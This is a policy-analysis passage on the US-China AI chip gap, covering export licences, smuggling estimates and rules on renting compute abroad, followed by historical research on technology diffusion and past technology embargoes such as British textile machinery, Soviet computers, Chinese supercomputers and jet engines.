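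This comparison is between single chips, but a buyer can make up for slower chips by ordering more of them. Performance per dollar better measures what a budget can buy, and by that measure the gap fell from 5.16 times to 2.57 times. The same money therefore buys Chinese companies about twice as much computing as before.

A fixed limit also becomes stricter as chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit processing speed of Nvidia's data centre chips has doubled about every 17 months. If that pace continued and the H200 remained the best chip China could buy, the gap would return to 23.6 times about four years after the B300, without any new rule.

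The effect on the two countries' total compute depends on how many chips arrive. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licensing records, which also cover a similar chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and officials approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). In the table, each chip counts as one H100e, and both countries' stocks are assumed to have otherwise grown 2.6-fold during 2026, from 14 million and 2 million H100e.

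| Chips delivered to China in 2026 | China's stock at the end of 2026 | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 million H100e | 7 times |
| 100,000 | 5.3 million H100e | 6.9 times |
| 880,000 (all those approved) | 6.1 million H100e | 6 times |
| 3.4 million (all those requested) | 8.6 million H100e | 4.2 times |

The second row is probably closest to what happened. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At about $25,000 each, a typical price for an H100, that is just under 100,000 chips.

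Beijing was the main obstacle. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Chinese companies had to keep most of the H200s the US allowed them to buy outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That many chips would cost about $15 billion, over six times Nvidia's reported sales to China for the quarter, so either the count is too high or most of the chips had not yet appeared in Nvidia's sales.

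On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the company's chair, Harvey Jones, saying national security was "making major changes in our marketplace". Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for months for the H200 decision, had resigned as chief executive the week before.

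Three days after Nvidia's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that no further limits on older Nvidia chips were necessary because "the proper chip restrictions are in place". His department had just written the rule on rented compute, so he was partly defending its work. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) also reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, two companies the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. Mast highlighted those approvals, so the president faces pressure from within the Republican party for tighter controls. For now Washington permits the sales and Nvidia declines to make them, but either could quickly change course.

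### How many chips get through anyway

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. Epoch AI reached this figure by estimating the amount of smuggled compute in two ways.

One estimate, by Epoch AI, counts chips diverted from legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press reports allege that chips equal to about 280,000 H100s were diverted, and two cases account for almost 90% of that total. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of chips to a front company. In the other, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centres. Epoch AI lowers the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may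 have gone elsewhere, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gives an estimate of 530,000 H100 equivalents. The increase assumes that investigators find about a quarter of all cases, roughly the detection rate for tax evasion.

The other estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. After an allowance for chips that bypass dealers, this gives 700,000 chips. The two estimates are similar, but the top of each one's range is about ten times the bottom, so some agreement was likely anyway.

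China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025. If the low, median or high estimate of smuggled chips is added to that total, the United States would have about 9, 7.5 or 5 times as much compute as China. Uncertainty about smuggling alone therefore changes the estimated gap by a factor of nearly two.

Trade records provide separate but circumstantial evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents. Chinese importers have little reason to hide restricted chips from customs, because selling them is legal in China. But two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, and not every server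 contains AI chips.

Chip smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates, partly because the H20 restriction left buyers with fewer legal choices. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. For buyers with the right contacts, the ban therefore works like a 50–100% tax, so a fixed budget buys half to two thirds as many chips.

Buyers who can get H200s legally still have a reason to smuggle newer chips. At normal prices, a B300 offers 2.57 times as much processing performance per dollar as an H200. Even at double the price, a smuggled B300 would offer about 1.3 times as much, although its buyer risks losing the chip and gets no help from Nvidia if it fails. The demand for smuggled chips is largely for the newest ones, which are still illegal despite the recent loosening of export controls.

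### Renting instead of buying

Chips rented abroad are probably a larger leak than smuggled ones, since they supply about a million of the 2.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's count. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import chips.

The government had earlier closed a narrower route by requiring Chinese companies, from November 2023, to get a licence to buy restricted chips even for their offices and data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this requirement for exporters in May. Chinese companies could still rent chips owned by others.

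The November 2026 rule gives data centres that already serve Chinese companies 90 days to get a licence, so the deadline is 17 February 2027. Morrison Foerster explains that linked data centres count as one, so a provider can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across its network. Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 unlinked installations, each just under the limit, to replace a million H100e. That might work for serving users, but not for a large training run.

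A data centre that ignores the deadline faces "future export restrictions". The threat is serious because compute has been growing fast. If a provider can't buy new chips while its competitors expand 2.6-fold in a year, its share of the market falls by more than 60%. Countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and new licence requirements, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The rule's weak point is that it relies on the seller of the chips knowing who will use them. A Chinese company could rent compute through a shell company in a third country, much as smugglers already buy chips through shell companies.

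The legal basis for the denial is also untested. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that for nearly twenty years the American government held that providing cloud computing was not an export. The new rule works around this by controlling the chips that go into a data centre, but Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about earlier rentals contestable.

The Remote Access Security Act would give the government explicit power over rented compute. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. It also needs the president's signature and the approval of the Senate, where two Republicans and two Democrats sponsored a matching bill. The act would protect the new controls from court challenges more than from a change of policy, because a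 president who wanted looser controls could choose not to use the power.

### What the suppliers' governments could undo

American companies design most advanced AI chips, but factories in Taiwan make them, and the equipment and memory come partly from the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, had 91% of the market for high-bandwidth memory in 2023, and the American company Micron had the rest.

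If South Korea broke with the memory controls, China might gain far more computing power each year than it would from all the H200s that Washington approved for sale. Patel and colleagues calculate that enough HBM would let Huawei make about 3.8 million H100e in 2026 instead of the expected 880,000. The difference is more than three times the number of approved H200s.

Washington secures this cooperation with both pressure and rewards. In December 2024 it claimed authority over certain foreign-made chipmaking equipment containing even one American chip. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes exemptions for countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that adopted similar controls. In 2023 Rhodium Group's *All In* described the policy as a bet that industry and partner countries would eventually stop resisting. The bet has mostly succeeded so far,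 since the Netherlands agreed in March 2023 to restrict its best DUV machines as well as its EUV machines. But the allies lose sales by taking part, and CSIS warned that high American tariffs could make them less willing to cooperate.

Taiwan is a different kind of risk, because a war or blockade could stop production whatever its government wanted. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. That estimate covers the whole economy, and AI chips may be an exception. Nvidia depends on factories in Taiwan, while SMIC makes most of Huawei's chips in China. Losing Taiwan's output could therefore narrow the gap in new AI compute, even if it hurt China more overall.

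### What China does in return

China has tried to make the controls hurt the United States. In December 2024 it quickly responded to the new American rules by restricting exports of critical minerals to American military users, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). China also opened an investigation into Nvidia over its purchase of another company four years earlier.

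Pressure from China can loosen US export controls. In November 2025 a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies until 9 November 2026, as part of a trade truce in which China also put off new controls on rare-earth minerals. President Trump's decision to allow H200 sales also followed a summit with Xi Jinping. Once Washington is willing to bargain over its controls, how long they last depends partly on what China can offer or withhold.

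Beijing limits its own companies' chip purchases for a different reason, to reduce dependence on American technology. It restricted imports of the H20 after Washington allowed them again in July 2025, and did the same with the H200 a year later. These limits keep Chinese companies from getting many chips they want. The chips reported to be waiting in Hong Kong equal about 30% of China's entire stock at the end of 2025. While Beijing keeps these limits, lifting the American controls would narrow the gap much less than it would if Chinese companies could buy all the chips they want.

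## How fast did earlier technologies spread between countries?

Most countries can buy or rent any AI chips they can afford. Their place in the hierarchy depends less on denial than on how soon a new technology reaches them and how much they use it. Economists have measured both for technologies from the cotton spindle to the internet, and their results give a starting expectation for AI. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) found that countries adopted new technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. Recent technologies arrived much sooner, but poorer countries have made far less use of most of them.

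### How to date a technology's arrival

The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. Reliable records of first use are rare, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the dates from later statistics. Their data covered 15 technologies, including railways, cars, electricity and mobile phones, in 166 countries from 1820 to 2003. The statistics measured either the equipment in use, such as the number of cars, or its output, such as kilometres travelled by rail passengers.

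In their model, use of a technology grows quickly just after it arrives and more slowly later. Leaving out the terms for income, the curve is roughly

ln(amount in use) = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × ln(*t* − *T*)

where *t* is the year and *T* is the year of adoption. The last term adds growth of *c* / (*t* − *T*) a year, which is five times as fast ten years after adoption as it is after 50. If two countries have the same income but use is levelling off sooner in one of them, that country must have started earlier. Comin and Hobijn estimated *b* and *c* from American data, then looked for the values of *a* and *T* that best fitted each other country's curve.

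For steam and motor ships, whose invention is dated to an American patent of 1788, this method puts adoption at 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. These dates are estimated from the shape of each country's whole adoption curve, so they can differ from the year its first steamship entered service.

A 2008 draft by Comin and Hobijn put the average lag between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country at 47 years, based on usable dates for 836 of 1,278 combinations of country and technology. Most of the other dates implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented, often because the data were noisy or began too late. Among the usable dates, the lag shrank by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented, a trend that began long before computers.

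Countries can also change position. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan often adopted technologies invented before 1950 later than sub-Saharan Africa did, but they adopted newer ones about as fast as the rich countries.

### Faster arrival, unequal use

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method to 25 technologies and added a second measure, intensity of use, which is how much a country uses a technology once it has arrived. On a graph of use over time, late adoption moves a country's curve to the right and low intensity moves it down.

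Adoption lags have converged because they fell faster in the rest of the world than in Western countries (a group that includes Japan), but intensity has diverged. For each year later that a technology was invented, its intensity outside the West was another 0.5% lower relative to the Western level, which adds up to about 40% over a century.

| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag | Average intensity, compared with Western countries |
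|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 years | 71% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 48% |
| Mobile phone | 1973 | 14 years | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

The telegraph and the internet fit both trends. The telephone and the mobile phone fit only the first, since the lag fell from 49 years for the telephone to 14 for the mobile phone, but intensity rose from 34% to 48%. Mobile networks need no wire to each house, which probably helped poorer countries. Year of invention explains only 11% of the variation in intensity outside the West, so the general trend is a poor guide to any one technology. The intensity percentages come from a model that adjusts for differences in income, so they are an index and not a count of phones per person.

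Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri calculate that differences in how technologies spread can explain about three quarters of this increase. In the nineteenth century, the most important difference was that technologies arrived later outside the West, while in the twentieth it was that they were used less after they arrived. The income ratio grew even as the lag in adoption shrank, so quick access to a technology does not guarantee that a hierarchy will be temporary.

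Comin, Hobijn and Rovito find in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries' use of a typical technology converges by 4% a year, a rate that would halve a gap in about 17 years. But new technologies can open new gaps while the old ones close, and they also find that the same countries tend to lead in one technology after another.

The *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, concludes that the gap in intensity of use between developing and advanced economies is now narrowing. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, covers 31 technologies and puts average intensity in developing economies at 53% of the level in advanced ones. For the three invented after 1990, all generations of mobile network, it is 110% (2G), 98% (3G) and 135% (4G).

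The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The network data count everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Coverage cannot rise further in a rich country that covers its whole population, so the others were bound to catch up. Fink and colleagues still put developing economies at 44% for the internet. The gap opened again with the next generation of mobile networks. WIPO reports that 12% of Africans had access to 5G in 2023, compared with 74% of Europeans.

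### Does power come from inventing or from using?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that great powers rise more by using new technologies widely than by inventing them. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which improve for decades and gain uses across most of the economy. Ding thinks the gains from spreading such a technology through many ordinary industries are larger than the profits from dominating a few new ones, which are commonly thought to drive a country's rise. Spreading it takes decades and depends on what Ding calls skill infrastructure, the schools and training that produce large numbers of competent engineers.

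In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American factories. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, yet American businesses made wider use of computers and the United States stayed ahead. Ding has also argued that China is better at inventing technologies than at spreading them. On this view, denying China chips would do more harm by limiting how many businesses can use AI than by delaying its best model.

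A few industrial revolutions are a small sample, and each outcome had other possible causes. The United States of 1900, for example, also had a fast-growing population and plenty of land and minerals. In the Japanese case, it is hard to separate the effects of invention from those of use, because American companies both invented and adopted much of modern computing.

AI also differs from earlier technologies in that the inventor's country keeps profiting from foreign use and retains some control over it. A factory owned the electric motor it bought, whereas a company that rents an AI model pays for every use and can lose access overnight, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June 2026. Ding's mechanism also takes decades, and a lead in automated AI research might decide the contest sooner.

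Patents offer some evidence that the country where a technology is invented does not always gain the most from it. According to WIPO, American inventors take three years on average to build on a breakthrough from India, while Indian inventors take 11 years to build on an American one. The United States also reuses 70% of novel Chinese technologies within five years, while China reuses less than 5% of American ones. But these figures measure how inventors use foreign technology, and Ding's argument is about its use in factories and offices. They also show that the United States, the leading inventor, is the fastest user, so they give little support to the idea that a country can rise by use alone.

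### AI use in 2025 and 2026

WIPO reports that ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. This is not directly comparable with the 45-year average, because a few people trying a website would barely affect Comin and Hobijn's curves. ChatGPT's initial spread was so fast because it ran on computers, phones and networks that people already had. An earlier paper by Comin and Hobijn found that a country adopts a technology sooner if it has adopted the technology's predecessors. Education, openness to trade and the type of government also mattered.

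Microsoft publishes the broadest figures on how many people use AI. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how these figures are estimated for 147 economies, using anonymous data from Microsoft's products adjusted for the devices people have in each economy. The figures estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period.

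| Period | Global North | Global South | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

The 2025 figures come from Microsoft (2026), those for early 2026 from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and the latest from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Microsoft describes the divide as widening. The difference in percentage points has grown, but the ratio has barely changed. Use in the Global South will reach the North's present level in three years if it keeps growing by about 20% a year, or in about four and a half years if it keeps adding the same number of percentage points each year.

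A country's compute is a poor guide to how many of its people use AI. The United States has 72% of the world's AI compute but ranked 21st in AI use in the second quarter of 2026, with 33% of its people using it. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) puts the share at over 70% in the United Arab Emirates, 64% in Singapore and 13% in Thailand.

Internet access explains much more of the gap in AI use between the Global North and South. About 90% of people in the North have it, compared with 66% in the South. Counting only people online, roughly 31% in the North and 23% in the South used AI in early 2026, so the ratio of North to South falls from 1.8 to 1.3. Income and language matter as well. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds that the gap widens sharply in countries where output per person is below $20,000. It also finds lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have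 little digital text, even after allowing for income and internet access.

Better models can remove the language barrier without any effort by the country itself. On one test of knowledge and reasoning, GPT-4o scored 75% in English and 69% in Japanese, while GPT-5 scored 85% in English and 87% in Japanese. The share of Japanese people using AI rose by about a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, though new government policies may also have helped.

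Microsoft's measure counts a person who asked one question the same as a programmer who runs agents all day. Measures of how much people use AI show a much larger gap between countries. Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks use of its Claude models, reported in September 2025 that a country with 1% more income per person typically had about 0.7% more Claude use per working-age person. At that rate, a country with ten times the income per person would have about five times the use per working-age person. In India, programming made up over half of Claude use, compared with about a third worldwide, which suggests that AI had spread less widely through the rest of the economy. However, Claude is only one company's product, and it is unusually popular with programmers.

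Spending on cloud computing is similarly unequal. The World Bank's *Compute* estimates that high-income countries bought 84% of American cloud exports in 2023, while lower-middle-income countries bought 2% and low-income countries almost none. These figures cover far more than AI and exclude Chinese providers.

None of these sources is a good guide to China. Anthropic does not offer Claude there, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that Microsoft's coverage is limited in parts of the country.

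### How far the comparison reaches

Extending Comin and Mestieri's trends to 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, gives an adoption lag of about eight years in Western countries and nine elsewhere. Intensity of use outside the West would be only 20% of the Western level, or 51% if the same calculation uses Fink and colleagues' trend. History therefore supports expecting a large gap in use but gives little indication of its size.

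The evidence is also more limited than it looks, because the hundreds of pairs of countries and technologies involve only 15 to 31 technologies, some of them closely related, such as rail freight and rail travel. Comin and Mestieri also chose major technologies with data from both rich and poor countries, so their sample leaves out technologies that hardly spread.

None of these technologies did much to improve itself. A country that got telephones late could still make the same calls as everyone else. A country might start using AI models on the day of release, or download open-weight ones, and still fall behind if it could afford only old or small models while the best ones improved quickly. AI could also speed up its own spread, for example by translating instructions or teaching people how to use it.

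The studies measure how long users waited to get a technology, mostly from suppliers who were willing to sell it. They don't measure how long the inventor's country stayed ahead in making it. A country could import generators and have electric light decades before it could build a generator itself. For a country such as Kenya or Peru, which is unlikely to build frontier models, the user's lag is probably the one that matters. China wants to make its own chips and frontier models, and adoption lags provide no base rate for how long that takes.

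## How long did earlier attempts to withhold technology work?

Governments have often tried to keep technology from rivals, with very uneven results. Britain banned exports of textile machinery, but an American mill was running copies within about 20 years. The Soviet Union, under a Western embargo, stayed seven or eight years behind in large computers. China built the world's fastest supercomputer little more than a year after news broke that Washington had refused it American chips. But China trailed by about 30 years in jet engines, even though a British company had licensed it to make one.

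### Textile machines and the people who built them

Britain first tried to keep skilled workers at home, with a 1719 law that forbade craftsmen to emigrate to France or any other rival country, according to a history published by Grove Atlantic. At the time, officials worried mostly about losing iron founders and watchmakers. After 1750, foreign spies turned to the new textile machines, and Parliament also banned exports of tools and machinery.

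Few books explained how the machines worked, so the best way to acquire a machine was to hire someone who had built or run one. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes how John Holker, born near Manchester, spent decades recruiting English workmen for the French government. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left for America in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had spinning machines running in Rhode Island, 21 years after Richard Arkwright patented the design.

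The ban probably accounts for only part of that delay. Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* found that markets and technical obstacles also determined when machines reached the Philadelphia region. Britain also had an unusual number of mechanics who could build and repair such machines, an advantage the ban did not create.

Enforcement was also weak. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) uses government records to show that the bans became steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce. According to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post on Jeremy's work, smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance. British machine makers also lost sales. In his 1832 chapter *On the Exportation of Machinery*, Babbage complained that the law sacrificed their interests, much as Nvidia complains about chip controls today.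 Parliament let artisans emigrate from 1824 and lifted the ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

### Soviet copies of IBM computers

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies agreed through a committee called CoCom on what not to sell to the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union started close to the frontier in computing. In 1951 it completed the first stored-program electronic computer in continental Europe, two years after Britain's first (Goodman 1979, *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*).

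The Soviet Union then fell behind partly by choice. Its leaders kept their distance from the Western computer industry and saw little use for computers outside science and engineering. IBM built over 14,000 of its 1400 series computers between 1960 and 1963. Soviet factories took about 15 years to build perhaps 3,000 machines of two models, the M-20, which the military used, and its successor. Goodman thinks the military could have had better computers sooner if it had pressed for them.

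In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies decided to copy IBM's System/360, calling their version Ryad. Much of what they needed was easy to get. They legally bought some smaller IBM machines, joined IBM's main user group and read its manuals. *Time* reported that Soviet agents had apparently also taken an IBM 360 from West Germany. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) concluded that IBM's technical documents had helped more than captured machines. Even so, Goodman found that copying the System/360 took as long as IBM had needed to develop it.

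| Date | What the estimate compares | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | First stored-program computer, against Britain's | 2 years |
| 1970s | Ryad, against the IBM models it copied | 7 to 8 years |
| 1970s | The same, allowing for quantity, quality and value for money | 11 to 12 years |
| 1984 | Individual technologies | 3 years for internal memory, over 10 for magnetic disks |
| 1988 | Many computer technologies | 5 to 10 years |

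The middle three rows come from the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), and the last comes from a National Research Council study, as described in a news report archived by SAILDART (1988). In 1980 the CIA expected the Soviet bloc's general-purpose computers of the late 1980s to match Western ones of the early 1970s, a lag of about 15 years. The 1988 estimate covers a wider range of technologies, but it suggests that the CIA's forecast overestimated the lag.

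In 1985, the CIA listed only domestic causes for the Soviet lag. Planners could not react quickly to design changes, secrecy kept engineers from learning about each other's work, and factories had to meet quotas even if quality suffered. The CIA also blamed a domestic problem, poor Soviet metals, for low output at a factory in Yerevan. A Japanese company had built the factory to make plated-wire memory, an early way of storing data, and handed it over in December 1976 with extensive documentation. The factory could make 120 million bits a year but made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, less than 5% of capacity. Its product was already going out of date, as the Japanese company stopped making this kind of memory the year it handed over the factory.

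East Germany faced the same embargo as the Soviet Union but made better copies of IBM's computers. Its Ryad computer ran IBM's operating system without changes, while Hungarian engineers failed to run an IBM program on a Soviet-designed model. Goodman thinks closer contact with Western specialists may explain why some Soviet allies were more capable. Japanese companies adopted IBM's design most successfully, but they had both a market economy and open access to Western technology, so we can't tell from their example how much each contributed.

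The embargo probably did the most harm in chipmaking. An earlier CIA report found that it had denied the Soviet computer industry technology it "desperately" needed for mass-producing integrated circuits. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) reports that the Soviets admitted their factories could no longer make the parts needed to keep copying Western computers. The Academies' experts wanted most computers to come off the control list automatically after a few years, but not the equipment for making them, because that equipment stays useful much longer and a country without it struggles to build its own industry.

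### The chips for Tianhe-2

In August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to supply processors for certain Chinese supercomputers. Intel applied and the department refused (The Register, April 2015). According to CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects*, the official reason was that Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine had allegedly been used for "nuclear explosive activities".

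Tianhe-2 was then the world's fastest computer and ran entirely on Intel chips. Its owners had planned to double its size in 2015, according to TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel with a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China*. In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the TOP500 ranking with processors designed and made in China (TOP500, 2016). The supercomputing conference SC16 (2016) put it at 2.75 times as powerful as Tianhe-2.

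This project began before the refusal. TOP500's *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93 Petaflop Machine* (2016) notes that the same Chinese organisation had installed a smaller computer with an earlier version of the processor in 2011. Denial may have brought the project more money and urgency. Dongarra (2016), one of the ranking's editors, summed up China's attitude afterwards as "Anything but from the US" and listed three separate supercomputer projects. The upgrade of Tianhe-2 slipped to 2017 at the earliest, so the laboratory that Washington had singled out lost at least two years, while China kept first place.

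TaihuLight has 10.6 million cores, at 260 per processor, so it needed only about 41,000 processors. A government can pay for that many even if each is expensive and many are faulty. Chinese buyers bought about 4 million AI chips in 2025, roughly a hundred times as many. TaihuLight is therefore good evidence that China can build one outstanding machine without American chips, but poor evidence that it can supply a whole industry.

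### Jet engines

The principles of jet engines have been public for decades, but few countries can make good ones. Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues find in *Powering Proliferation* that Chinese engines have historically been about 30 years behind Western ones. In 1976 Rolls-Royce sold China the rights and machinery to make its Spey engine. Production should have started in about ten years, but the first Chinese-made Speys were not produced until 2013.

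China had plenty of other help. Russia supplied whole assembly lines for a fighter aircraft and sent engineers to work in Chinese factories. Chinese spies also collected manufacturing secrets from Western companies. Western countries restricted arms sales after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, but Rolls-Royce kept exporting Spey engines for a time and Russia soon became the main supplier. Denial therefore explains little of the lag. Holderness and colleagues blame dependence on imported machine tools and a lack of the practical knowledge that engineers gain only from long experience. As of about 2022, Chinese engines lasted at best a quarter as long as Western ones.

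Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that advanced weapons have become too complex to copy cheaply. Before the First World War, Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, but China has struggled to match American fighters. Reliability is a large part of the difficulty. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli add that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. Chipmakers can tolerate a much higher failure rate because they test each chip and discard the defective ones.

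The lag remains but may be shrinking. China has been racing since 2016 to develop an engine for its C919 airliner, according to Asia News Network's *Why China is racing to develop its own commercial jet engine*. The engine has passed most of its certification tests and could win approval in 2027 or 2028, according to *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* (于, 2026). Its makers want it to burn 7% less fuel than the Western engine the C919 uses now. Washington briefly suspended exports of that Western engine in 2025, which gave China another reason to finish its own.

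### What separated short delays from long ones

| Technology | Practical skill needed | Pace of improvement | Target's home market | Suppliers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textile machines | High | Slow | Large | One country, weak enforcement | About 20 years for spinning |
| Soviet computers | High | Fast | Small and badly served | Mostly united | 7 to 8 years or more |
| Chinese supercomputer | High, but already acquired | Fast | One state buyer | One country | None in rank |
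| Jet engines | Very high | Slow | Mostly military | Divided | About 30 years |
| AI chips | Very high | Fast | Very large | United on the best equipment | Still open |

Practical skill seems to have mattered more than unity among suppliers, since the longest lag arose where suppliers were willing to sell. Making AI chips, and especially the machines that print them, takes the same kind of skill. That skill can still spread when people change jobs. The former ASML engineers who helped build China's prototype lithography machine did roughly what Slater had done. Software, including open-weight AI models, is far easier to copy than chips. The CIA estimated that a Soviet team would need one to four years to copy a microprocessor, while a novice could copy a program immediately.

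A lag matters more when the technology improves quickly. In 1985 a Sun workstation, a powerful desktop computer, cost about $10,000 for each million instructions per second, and by 1990 the price was under $750. At that rate, a buyer limited to seven-year-old machines would pay nearly 40 times as much for the same computing. At the recent pace of improvement in Nvidia's data centre chips, a chip seven years behind would be about 30 times slower. A Soviet-sized lag would therefore be a much greater handicap in AI chips than a longer lag would be in engines, where a 7% fuel saving is a worthwhile advance.

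A large home market helps chipmakers because they learn by producing. American chipmakers told the CIA that high volumes helped them quickly find the steps that were spoiling their chips. Companies outside the communist countries shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Soviet computers also often stood idle. Goodman quotes a complaint about an institute in Uzbekistan that ran its machine for three hours a day instead of 15, in a room with no air conditioning. China has some idle data centres too, but its large technology companies want every chip they can get.

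Chinese toolmakers are also learning by supplying their home market. The Internet Governance Project, which opposes the controls, cites CSIS figures showing that domestic suppliers' share of China's chipmaking equipment market rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. The share was under 15% before the controls. Since December 2025, companies that want approval for new chipmaking capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. The Soviet Union never had customers on this scale, which is the best reason to expect a shorter lag this time.

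Today's suppliers agree on withholding extreme ultraviolet machines but on little else. China's imports of chipmaking equipment have reached a record $51.1 billion a year, almost five times the level of a decade earlier. Over that decade the American share fell from 23% to 9% as Japan, the Netherlands and Singapore sold more. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would push allies to restrict more of this trade.

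Some products are also harder to control than others. The National Academies' experts proposed treating a computer product as an uncontrollable commodity if it met six of eight conditions. An H100 meets five fairly clearly.

- Manufacturers have made more than a million.
- Allowing for inflation, it costs less than the limit of $25,000 set in 1991.
- Buyers can get it through several channels and in large lots.
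- Other chips can do similar work.
- It takes up less than a cubic metre.

A single H100 fails one condition for being a commodity, that at least two countries outside the controls make the product. Whether it meets the other two, that anyone can buy it and that it needs no service from its maker, is debatable. It is still close to being a commodity, which helps explain why so many reach China. A cluster of 100,000 is more like the supercomputers of 1991, which experts thought governments could control because the machines were large, few and dependent on their suppliers for support.

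### What four cases cannot settle

With four cases and at least four conditions, many explanations fit the evidence equally well. For example, jet engines required the most skill, but they also had to be the most reliable, and either requirement could explain their long lag. The lags also measure different things, from the first working mill to the general quality of an industry.

The choice of cases matters even more. Brookings, which argues for looser chip controls, cites work by James Lewis of CSIS on export controls that backfired, but a list of failures is weak evidence of how often controls fail. Historians have little to study when a rival gave up or never learned that a technology existed. Leaks are also hard to count. The National Academies report a Soviet estimate that about 70% of the items the country acquired from the West in the late 1970s were subject to export controls. But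 elsewhere they warn that the few smuggling and spying cases investigators uncover may not be typical.

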